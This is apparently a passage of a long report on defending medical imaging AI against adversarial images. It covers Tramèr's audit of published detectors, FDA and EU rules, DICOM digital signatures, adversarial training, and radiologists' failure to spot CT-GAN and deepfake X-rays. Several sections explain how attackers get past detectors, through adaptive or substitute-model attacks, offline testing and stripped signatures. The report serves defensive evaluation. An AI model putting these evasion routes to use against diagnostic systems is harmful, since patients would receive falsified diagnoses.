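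Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message such as 011 and knows there is an error. If the receiver can assume that noise flipped at most one bit, it can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, here 111. In the theorem, clean images take the place of valid messages, and the search in step 2 takes the place of choosing the nearest one.

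Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε by flagging any image for which another image within ε/2 would get a different finding. In principle, then, the option to flag images can double the size of attack that a system withstands, but cannot increase it further.

Results for certified defences, which have a mathematically proven minimum robust accuracy, fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considers had a robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

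### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier g is far too slow to use. Step 2 searches a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels, and for a neural network no known method can do this reliably. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector. Robust classification might be possible in principle but too slow in practice, while robust detection might be fast.

Tramèr doubts this, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already make a network classify all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but the network does much worse on new images. The classifier g also needs no extra training data, and uses its unlimited computing power only when it classifies an image. He presents this as evidence and says the question is open.

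The theorem's other limit is that it applies only when testers measure the size of an attack with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to x′ by way of x̂ is never shorter than going directly). The proof relies on this rule when it adds two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε. The largest change to any pixel and the ordinary distance between images both obey the rule. The size of a patch stuck onto an image doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover the patterned sticker on a camera lens that Finlayson and colleagues describe.

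### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Most developers of detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection, but he could calculate a minimum for it from three numbers that many of them do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + clean error)

The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, and the clean error is the share of unaltered images that the diagnostic model misclassifies. Adding these two to the false-alarm rate can count an image twice, for example if the model misclassifies it and the detector also flags it, so the true accuracy may be higher than the formula gives. The formula also relies on the developers' claim that their attacks were the worst possible. Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose developers published only an AUC.

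Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an overall distance of 4.0, the clean error was 5%, the miss rate at most 19% and the false-alarm rate at most 20%. These add up to at most 44%, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, some classifier must then read at least 56% of images correctly under every attack up to a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was correct on only 10%. Given this gap, Tramèr thought the adaptive attack that Raghuram and colleagues had used was probably too weak.

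He applied the same check to fourteen detectors, testing two of them on two image collections each. The table shows five of the sixteen results, including those for the 2019 detectors by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 overall | 99% | 72% |
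| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 overall | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 overall | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the published rates implied a classifier 2 to 74 percentage points better than any then known. Either the groups had made unreported breakthroughs in robust classification, or their detection rates were too high. Tramèr thinks the rates were too high, mainly because most of the groups had tested only fixed attacks. Some of the medical detectors in the previous section are also based on LID or the Mahalanobis distance.

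A detector can pass this check and still be weak. Roth and colleagues claimed a rate below the best classifier's accuracy, which looked plausible, but their detector was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken in 2020.

### The same check on a chest X-ray detector

Nobody has published this check for Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector, but their figures are detailed enough to do it here. Their ResNet50V2 model had a clean error of 6% on children's chest X-rays. Among the three attacks with a fixed budget, FGSM gave the worst result, with a miss rate of 1.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. These three rates add up to 10.4%, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 89.6%.

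Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska illustrate their method with an FGSM change of 0.01, or 1% of the intensity range. If their detection tests used the same budget, the theorem implies that a classifier exists that reads about 90% of these X-rays correctly under every possible change of up to 0.005, slightly more than one grey level in 256. Ma and colleagues' pneumothorax model failed under most attacks at a slightly smaller budget, so 90% would be striking for an ordinary model, though perhaps not for one trained to resist attacks.

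To settle the question, someone would have to train such a robust model on the same X-rays and attack it as strongly as possible with half the detector's budget. If the model's accuracy stayed near 90%, the detector's figures would be plausible, though still unproven. If it fell to 70%, it would be hard to believe that those figures applied to anything but the fixed attacks.

The comparison would also need separate results for healthy and ill patients. Of the 624 test X-rays, 390 show pneumonia, so a useless model that always answers "pneumonia" scores 62.5% robust accuracy at any budget. The problem is worse for the retinal photographs, where 506 of 640 show disease and a model that always answers "disease" scores 79.1%. The same calculation for ResNet50V2 on these photographs, again with FGSM, gives only 68.1%, which is too low to arouse suspicion however good or bad the detector is.

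### How much an attacker in a hospital would know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) largely accepts the case for adaptive testing. Its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) cites Tramèr's theorem and calls detection equivalent to robust classification, but omits the theorem's factor of two and impossibly slow search. It recommends that developers test defences against strong adaptive attacks and try to break their own. The three kinds of defence it considers most promising are adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an image. Detectors are not among them. None of this binds a hospital or a vendor, since NIST described the 2024 edition of its guidelines as voluntary.

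The main objection to testing with a fully informed attacker is that such an attacker is unlikely in a closed hospital network. An intruder who can alter files in the PACS may not have a copy of the diagnostic model, let alone the detector. NIST says that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, which testers make to study the worst case, and that attacks with little or no knowledge are the most practical.

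Known attacks outside medicine support the objection. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

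But these cases don't support tests with fixed attacks. The attackers did not use FGSM or PGD either, so a detector's success against those methods is weak evidence of how it would handle a cropped or blurred scan. A hospital that expects only crude tampering should test its detector on that.

Defenders of adaptive testing also reply that attackers can buy and study commercial products, as Levy and colleagues argue for diagnostic models. NIST gives an example from email security, where researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's protection system and used what they learned to get past the real one. NIST adds that this was a demonstration and did not lead to real attacks.

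An attacker may not need access to the product. Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew the type of detector but did not have the trained copy. For the kernel density detector on MNIST, they gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attack worked as well as before, with no larger changes to the digits. For the detector that switches off random parts of the network, they built attacks on a substitute trained on different images. Of these attacks, 90% also worked on the original, and 98% did when the changes were 15% larger. In medicine, attackers could train a substitute on public collections of chest X-rays.

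Very little about some detectors is secret. The one by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska needs no training, and its method, noise level and rule for setting the threshold are all public. Anyone with the diagnostic model and some clean X-rays could rebuild it almost exactly.

A hospital can reasonably expect many attackers to know less about its detector than the testers did, so the detector may catch a larger share of attacks than the adaptive test suggests. How much larger depends on what the attackers have learned, which the hospital can't measure. Of these rates, only the one measured against an informed attacker doesn't depend on the detector's details staying secret.

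## The view that the requirement should follow from a risk analysis

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens to patients when it misses an attack, and a detection rate doesn't measure that, even when it comes from a strong adaptive test.

A detection rate of 90% might be ample for a model that sorts images for radiologists and far too low for one that reads images in place of a specialist. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort the day's chest X-rays so that radiologists, who still read every image, see the most suspicious ones first. If an attacker hides a collapsed lung from the model and the detector misses the change, the patient waits longer. A clinic uses another model to read retinal photographs of people with diabetes, and sends patients home if the model finds no disease. If an attacker hides disease there and the detector misses the change, the disease may go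 unnoticed until the next screening. False alarms also have different consequences. A wrongly flagged X-ray goes back to its ordinary place in the queue, but a wrongly flagged retinal photograph needs a specialist to read it, and the clinic may have bought the model because it had no specialist.

Regulators and standards bodies expect each manufacturer to work out how its device could harm patients, choose protections in proportion to the harm, and show that each protection works. Any required detection rate comes from that analysis, because regulators and standards bodies don't set one rate for all devices.

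### Grading a risk without a probability

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer lists the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and adds controls until the remaining risk is within limits that the manufacturer itself sets. For example, a manufacturer might find that a worn valve causes one infusion pump in 10,000 to fail each year and that one in 20 of these failures injures a patient, which makes one injury a year per 200,000 pumps.

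Nobody can do this calculation for attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance on what manufacturers should submit about security, states that neither past data nor modelling can give the likelihood of a security incident. Last year's valve failures are a good guide to next year's, but attackers may ignore a product for years and then attack every hospital that uses it.

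FDA therefore recommends a security risk assessment alongside the safety assessment under ISO 14971. In place of probability it uses exploitability, which means how easily, and by what technical means, someone could make use of a weakness. Applied to adversarial images, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer maps the routes by which an altered image could reach the diagnostic model. FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it.
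2. It grades how hard the attack is for someone with that access. The grade depends on whether the attacker needs a copy of the model, for example, or can build the attack on a substitute.
3. It grades the harm to a patient, and considers whether one attack could harm many patients at once. An intruder in the PACS could alter a whole day's scans.
4. It adds a control, such as a detector, and grades the risk again.
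5. It passes the result to the safety assessment, which also has to cover any new hazards that the control creates. For a detector, these include repeat scans after false alarms.

The result of step 4 depends on how the manufacturer tested the detector. FDA warns that if a penetration tester (someone hired to break into the product) can exploit a weakness, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages. A manufacturer whose tester got past the detector with an adaptive attack would have little basis for calling the attack difficult, even if the detector catches 95% of PGD images. A careful risk analysis therefore needs the same adaptive tests that the previous view requires, but under this view a poor result may be acceptable if a radiologist reads every image.

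FDA also explains that a rare software fault may be acceptable for safety but can still be a serious security problem, because an attacker can look for the conditions that trigger it and trigger it continuously. Diagnostic models have errors of this kind. An attacker can add to every image the exact pattern of tiny changes that reverses a finding, even though that pattern almost never occurs in an ordinary X-ray.

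FDA assumes that the attacker controls the network, which weakens the argument that a closed hospital network keeps well-informed attackers away. But controlling the network doesn't give the attacker the diagnostic model or the detector, so the manufacturer still has to judge what the attacker knows. FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case or justify a milder one for the whole life of the device. If the justification is that the detector is secret, it would have to stay secret for as long as hospitals use the device.

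### American law, guidance and standards

The binding rule in the United States is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets this to include any device with a network, cloud or USB connection, so nearly every diagnostic model qualifies.

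Section 524B requires the manufacturer to have a plan for vulnerabilities found after the sale, maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, provide security updates, and list the device's software components. Failing to maintain the processes or provide the updates is a prohibited act. The section doesn't mention altered images or set a detection rate.

The 2026 guidance explains how to meet these duties, but is not binding. FDA mentions AI only as one of the technologies to which its general security objectives apply, and doesn't discuss adversarial images. It recommends that manufacturers show that each control counters its intended threat, try malformed and unexpected inputs, and commission penetration tests. Penetration test reports should give the testers' expertise and independence, and the test's scope, length, methods and findings. FDA suggests repeating security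 tests at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

FDA asks manufacturers to track only three security figures: the share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, the time it took to fix them, and the time until the fix reached devices in use. It does not ask them to track a detector's detection rate or false-alarm rate, though a manufacturer could include these as evidence that the detector works.

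A detector fits this guidance only partly. The closest of FDA's eight categories of security control is the detection and logging of security events. FDA also wants security "built in" rather than "bolted on" after the design is finished, but developers promote detectors partly because a hospital can add one to a model it already uses. A manufacturer can plan for a detector from the start, but one that a hospital adds later is what FDA calls a compensating control, a safeguard outside the device's design that the user puts in place. FDA accepts such controls for devices already on the market when a full fix in the design isn't possible.

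The guidance also has a gap that affects detectors. FDA asks manufacturers for less security documentation when a device change is unlikely to affect security. One of its examples is an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Retraining a diagnostic model could fit that description, but it changes the features in the model's inner layers. A detector that relies on those features, like the ones Ma and colleagues tested, would need a new threshold and new tests. FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for any type of change.

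FDA addresses AI more directly in a second document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft marked "Not for implementation" in July 2026. According to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft lists model evasion, the crafting of inputs to deceive a model, among the threats specific to AI. *10x Coffee Talk*, from the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the draft suggests penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs.

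Other passages in the draft cover AI devices in general but would also help a reviewer judge a detector. FDA asks manufacturers to describe any algorithm that checks the quality of input data, including other companies' algorithms, and to explain how they chose their thresholds. A detector that sets images aside before anyone uses the finding could reasonably count as such a check. FDA also wants test data from hospitals that did not supply the development data, suggests at least three US sites in different regions, and asks for separate results for groups of patients. Separate results could reveal an imbalance like the one Watson and Al Moubayed found for X-rays of enlarged hearts.

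Manufacturers organize this work using standards and reports from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). FDA refers them to two, neither specific to AI. TIR57 describes how the security and safety assessments should inform each other, and SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk over a device's whole life, using the framework of ISO 14971. Another AAMI report, CR34971, applies ISO 14971 to AI.

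The most specific document is AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025), a 26-page consensus report. Its official scope covers threats that arise from data collection through maintenance, without naming any particular attack or setting a detection rate. AAMI chose this short format over a longer technical report because it considered the matter urgent. FDA added CR515 to its list of recognized standards in February 2026, though this doesn't make it compulsory. Arnett (2026) writes that recognition gives manufacturers a clearer reference and hospitals another document to ask about when they buy.

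### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples. A detector is one way to comply, but Article 15 doesn't require one or specify a detection rate.

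Article 9 of the same Act comes closer to a numerical requirement. Providers of high-risk systems must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before selling it.

The AI Act treats a medical AI system as high-risk if the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it. This includes nearly all software that helps diagnose patients. The same notified body checks compliance with both laws, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to manage information security according to the state of the art, but doesn't mention adversarial inputs.

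These duties don't apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to medical devices from August 2027. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could then add similar requirements through the medical device rules.

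European standards bodies are meant to fill in the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The standards committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their documents on robustness and cybersecurity were still drafts at the end of that year. Without a harmonised standard, each manufacturer and notified body has to decide what counts as an adequate test of a detector.

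| Document | Mentions adversarial inputs | Calls for testing | Sets a detection rate | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | No | Not specifically | No | Yes |
| FDA's 2026 guidance | No | Yes, including penetration tests | No | No |
| FDA's draft on AI devices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ISO 14971 | No | Yes, to verify risk controls | No | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes, against thresholds set beforehand | No, the provider chooses | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 |

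### A numerical goal for one device

Manufacturers and regulators do use numerical goals elsewhere in medical AI. IDx-DR checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and published the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Before the trial, they set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorized it that year.

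These goals fit the view that requirements should follow from use. They applied to one device, used to detect a particular level of disease in primary care patients. A sensitivity of 85% would be poor for a test used to make the final decision on surgery, but it can be worthwhile in screening, where many patients would otherwise have no eye examination.

The system met its 85% sensitivity goal, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%. A rule for detectors would have to specify whether the measured rate or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach the goal, which affects how many images the test needs.

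A goal for a detector would also have to include a description of the attacker. Abràmoff and colleagues could recruit patients like those who would later use the system, but no comparable sample of future attacks exists.

### Failure rates in industrial safety

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in an industrial tank gets too high. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, it defines four safety integrity levels, each a range of average probabilities that the system fails when needed. If a missed attack counts as a failure, each level corresponds to a range of detection rates.

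| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 (highest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A detector that catches 95% of attacks misses one in 20, which puts it in the lowest band, so 95% is not a high rate for a safety system by this measure. The average of 94.8% that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report would fall in the same band. Babuc's detector, which caught 84.6% of FGSM attacks, would not reach any band.

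A detection rate of 99.5% doesn't by itself qualify a detector for level 2 under IEC 61508. The standard's calculated probabilities are mainly for hardware that fails at random, such as a relay that sticks. It handles design faults separately, through requirements on how engineers develop and check the system, because a design fault causes a failure every time the same conditions arise. A missed attack is more like a design fault. Most detectors give the same image the same score each time, so an altered image that passes once will keep passing.

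An attacker can also try repeatedly. Suppose each new altered image had an independent 5% chance of passing the detector. The attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts, and a 90% chance after 45. If the attacker made these attempts in the hospital, the detector would probably raise several alarms first. Someone with a copy of the detector could test the images elsewhere and send the hospital only the one that passed.

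Adding a second detector helps less than adding a second safety system does in industry. If two valves each fail one time in 20, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 400, which is good enough for level 2. But two detectors don't fail independently if an attacker looks for an image that passes both.

FDA tells manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks for security, which would be the same mistake. Such a check is a short number calculated from a file, and the receiver recalculates it to see whether the file has changed. A common 32-bit version misses about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, far better than the highest band of IEC 61508 requires. But an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new number to match, so the check won't detect the change. IEC 61508 itself calls for a separate security analysis where deliberate interference with a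 system is foreseeable.

### Whether regulators should set a number

Without a required rate, weak evidence may be enough to get a detector accepted. A manufacturer could describe the risk of adversarial images, name its detector as the control, and report that it detects 95% of FGSM and PGD attacks with a 3% false-alarm rate. FDA's 2026 guidance does not specifically call for the manufacturer to attack the detector as well.

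The usual security tests would probably miss the problem. FDA recommends checking that incoming data has the right format and values within safe limits, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values. Fuzz testing with random changes is also unlikely to help, because random noise affects a model far less than calculated noise of the same size. A penetration tester could find the weakness, but only with the skill to design an attack for that detector, and Tramèr and colleagues found that even the developers of published defences often failed to design such attacks.

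The manufacturer also grades its own risks, and it may decide the attack is too unlikely to matter. Participants in a discussion that Innolitics hosted disagreed on whether anyone had seen a real attack on a medical device's AI, and some thought the concern might be overstated. FDA's approach doesn't accept the absence of past attacks as proof that an attack is difficult, but a manufacturer that considers the attack unlikely has little reason to test thoroughly.

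Supporters of the risk-based approach can reply that requiring a specific detection rate would make matters worse. If the rule gave only a rate, manufacturers could meet it by testing against easy attacks. If it also specified the attacks, manufacturers would build detectors for those attacks, and the list would soon be out of date. The LID detector in Tramèr's audit would have met a 95% requirement, though Tramèr considers its published figures too high to believe.

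Reviewers can also reject weak evidence without a numeric requirement. FDA gives the example of software that relays patient alarms to a nursing station but lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. FDA could ask for more performance data and would probably refuse to clear the product if the data were inadequate. Manufacturers can discuss their security design with FDA before they submit, and the two can try to agree on a suitable test for the particular device.

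There is some evidence that reviewers use this power. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's security questions about AI devices, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. Its examples are control of data, poisoned training data and access to personal data, but not altered images, so it is weak evidence that reviewers examine detectors closely.

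The reply is convincing as an argument against one rate for every device, but much less so against requiring each manufacturer to choose a rate for its own device before testing and justify it by the harm a miss would cause. Article 9 of the AI Act will require something close to this, while FDA's draft asks only how the manufacturer determined its thresholds. Neither specifies how much the attacker in the test should know, so a manufacturer could set a demanding threshold and still meet it easily by testing against a fixed attack.

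## The view that images should be protected rather than screened

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals can avoid relying on detectors, which infer tampering from an image's pixels or from the model's response to them. In malware detection, self-driving cars or face recognition, the attacker usually supplies the input. A hospital makes its own scans and stores them until someone reads them, so it can keep intruders away from the files and check that each one hasn't changed since the scan. After getting past five published defences for medical images, Levy and colleagues advised PACS administrators to focus on securing their networks and devices rather than on detectors.

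Encrypting network traffic and installing updates would block many attacks, but hospital networks are less closed than this argument assumes. Levy and colleagues themselves cite more than 500 healthcare organizations that reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, and a billion medical images exposed from PACS networks in 2020. Their second recommendation, digital signatures, is stronger because it still works when an intruder is inside the network.

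### Checking an image before the model runs

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made a related proposal in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science*. The hospital would store a hash of each image when it is captured, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different code. Investigators could later compare the stored hash with that of the image the model received. The article suggests extending the US rules for clinical laboratories to cover such practices.

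Like a cyclic redundancy check, a hash doesn't stop an intruder who can replace both the image and the stored value. The hospital therefore needs a separate, well-protected store for the hashes. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The scanner keeps the private key secret, and every other computer can have the public key. The check works as follows:

1. The scanner calculates a hash of the pixels and of selected other fields in the file.
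2. It encrypts the hash with its private key. The result is the signature, which it writes into the file with a certificate stating whose public key will decrypt it.
3. The file travels through the PACS to the computer that runs the diagnostic model.
4. That computer checks that the certificate belongs to a scanner the hospital trusts, decrypts the signature with the public key, and calculates the hash again from the file it received.
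5. If the two hashes match, the model reads the image. If they differ, the computer withholds the image from the model and requests a fresh copy.

An intruder can alter the image and compute its new hash, but can't sign that hash without the scanner's private key. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the chance that an altered image has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The detection rate for changes made after signing is therefore practically 100%. It doesn't depend on the perturbation budget or on what the attacker knows about the model, so measuring it doesn't require an adaptive attack. The false-alarm rate, however, depends on how often the hospital's own software alters files.

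### Signatures in the DICOM standard

DICOM has included digital signatures for decades. *Supplement 41*, which added them, describes them as a first step and warns that they don't provide comprehensive security.

Levy and colleagues are referring to the creator signature, which DICOM (2024) describes as a "lifetime data integrity check" on the pixel data. It must also cover the image and study identifiers and any equipment details in the file. It need not cover the patient's name, although a manufacturer may include it. If the name is left out, someone could relabel a scan with another patient's name and the signature would stay valid. The receiving software could catch the change by comparing the study identifier with the hospital's records. A second type, the authorization signature in DICOM (2026), shows that the pixels are the ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image.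 It does not protect against invisible noise added before the approval.

Signing is optional, even for products that support it, so an attacker can easily get around the check by deleting the signature. The file then looks like any other unsigned image. To prevent this, the hospital has to know which scanners sign their images and refuse unsigned files from them.

The standard's cryptography is also old. It still permits MD5 and SHA-1, hash functions for which researchers can construct different files with the same hash. This could help someone who can prepare a file before it is signed, but it doesn't let an intruder alter an image that a scanner has already signed. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, March 2026), a draft from DICOM's security working group, proposes dropping SHA-1 for new signatures and adding newer methods,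 though signing would remain optional. It also notes that most systems no longer support the certificate format that the standard prescribes.

Few hospitals seem to use any of this. Levy and colleagues report that some scanners can create signatures, and the software toolkit DCMTK includes the creator signature. But Benoit Desjardins, who co-wrote a review of DICOM security, told Diagnostic Imaging that most of the standard's security features can't be used because manufacturers haven't implemented them. *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, an interview in Healthcare Innovation, attributes this to the work of managing keys and certificates and to manufacturers' belief that medical images were already safe. These are experts' impressions, and there seems to be no published count of hospitals that sign images or check signatures. A hospital can ask about a particular product, since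 DICOM (2022) requires manufacturers to declare when the product preserves, verifies or replaces signatures.

### What a signature cannot catch

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since signing, so it doesn't protect against earlier tampering. A scanner under an attacker's control will sign altered images, and anyone who steals its private key can sign them too. If someone puts a sticker on the camera lens, the photograph will include the sticker and still be correctly signed.

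The attacker may be the person who takes the picture. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that a dermatologist who wants an insurer's model to approve surgery may not need to alter the file, because photographing the mole at a chosen angle can be enough. A signature wouldn't prevent this, because the photograph is genuine. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson writes that many doctors who would never submit a fake image might be comfortable with rotating one or choosing the most favourable of several. He considered attacks on imaging models hypothetical at the time, because he knew of no insurer or regulator that used such models for approvals.

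Ordinary processing causes the opposite problem, making the signature fail on an image nobody has tampered with. Zhang and colleagues note that software handling compressed images may divide the pixel data differently, which can invalidate a signature even if the picture looks the same. Replacing the study identifiers before sending a scan to a vendor's cloud also invalidates the signature.

DICOM addresses this by having each system check the signatures it receives where possible, remove any that its own formatting may have invalidated, and sign the parts it verified. This keeps harmless changes from causing alarms, but the diagnostic model's computer may then rely on the PACS's signature instead of the scanner's. An intruder who controls the PACS and its signing key could alter an image and sign it again. The strongest protection requires the scanner's signature to reach the model intact.

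Images from outside the hospital are even harder to protect. A hospital may have no reason to trust another hospital's certificates, since DICOM leaves each site to decide how to issue and distribute them. A patient's phone photograph of a rash will usually have no DICOM signature.

### Training the model to withstand attacks

Adversarial training protects the model instead of the file, so it can help whether an image was altered before or after signing. Earlier comparisons of adversarial training with detection gave mixed results. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the general-purpose defences of the time noticeably reduced accuracy.

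A recent experiment found no such loss. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a program that judges CT image quality in place of human observers, to help hospitals find the lowest usable radiation dose. The program looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 mm across, in scans of a plastic test object. It rates how confident an observer would be that a cylinder is there (the classification task) and estimates its position (the localization task).

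At first, the researchers added ready-made adversarial images to the training data, which didn't help. They then computed new attacks against the network as it learned, and gave errors on clean and attacked images equal weight:

L = ½ × L(x) + ½ × L(x_adv)

Here L(x) is the error on a clean image and L(x_adv) is the error on its attacked version. Before this training, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against 52% of images in the classification task and 55% in the localization task. Training on classification attacks reduced its success rate to 7%. When the training also included localization attacks, the rate was 13%, though it is unclear from the study which task this figure applies to. The program's agreement with human observers stayed about the same.

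Results against the one-step FGSM attack were less favourable. After the classification training, the attack almost never worked with changes of up to about 0.01 of the intensity range, but its success rate still rose to about 60% at around 0.1. Its success rate against the original program had peaked at about 75%.

The 7% may also be too optimistic. A Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and it normally succeeds almost every time against an undefended network. Here it succeeded only 52% of the time before the training, so the search probably often got stuck, perhaps because the researchers had to convert the program's single confidence score into four classes before attacking it. A better-designed attack might also fool the retrained program more often. Plastic cylinders are also much simpler than patients, and two of the five defences that Levy and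 colleagues defeated included adversarial training.

### Relying on a radiologist

A radiologist's ability to protect against an attack depends on whether the attacker changed what the image shows. Invisible noise fools the model but not the radiologist, who can diagnose correctly without noticing the tampering, as long as the model's answer doesn't influence the reading.

If the attacker adds or removes a tumour, the radiologist sees the false content too. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with CT-GAN, an image-generating network that inserts lung tumours into CT scans or erases them. They gave three radiologists a mix of 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an inserted tumour and judged 94% of those with an erased tumour healthy. Even after being told about the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the insertions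 and 87% of the removals. With only three readers, the percentages are rough, but the warning clearly helped less with removals, perhaps because an erased tumour leaves nothing to examine.

A larger study tested whether radiologists could spot X-rays made entirely by AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists real X-rays of various body parts mixed with images made by ChatGPT-4o, and then chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a generator from Stanford. RT Medical reports that only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes without being told to expect any. Once they knew, their average accuracy at telling real from fake was 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

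If the radiologists' errors were split evenly between fake and genuine X-rays, 75% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each would mean missing a quarter of the fakes and mistaking a quarter of the genuine X-rays for fakes. No hospital could work with that many false alarms. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that more experienced radiologists did no better. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 56% and 85% on the ChatGPT images, though newer models have replaced them.

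The test was harder in one respect than clinical practice, where radiologists usually know something about the patient. Radiology Business reports an expert panel's advice to compare a suspicious image with earlier scans and the medical history. A wholly invented X-ray may not match the patient's old fractures or implants, but CT-GAN changes only a small part of a real scan, so the rest would match.

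### The detector as a second layer

If a hospital checks image signatures, its detector matters most for images that arrive unsigned and for tampering that happens before signing. Tests should therefore include phone photographs, scans from other hospitals, and attacks that use stickers or chosen camera angles, as well as noise added to a file. The hospital can't relax the required detection rate just because most of its images are signed, since an attacker can choose to send an unsigned one.

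However, signatures can reduce false alarms. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 images a day, 900 of them with valid signatures, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 3%. Screening every image produces about 30 false alarms a day, while screening only the unsigned ones produces about three. But the detector then cannot catch a compromised scanner.

Adversarial training changes which attacks the detector has to catch. If the retrained model withstands small changes to an image, missing them does little harm, and the detector needs to be tested on the larger changes that still work. In the experiment by Balli and colleagues, that would mean testing changes of around 0.1 of the intensity range, far larger than those in many detector tests. The hospital also needs to test the detector again, as it would after any retraining.

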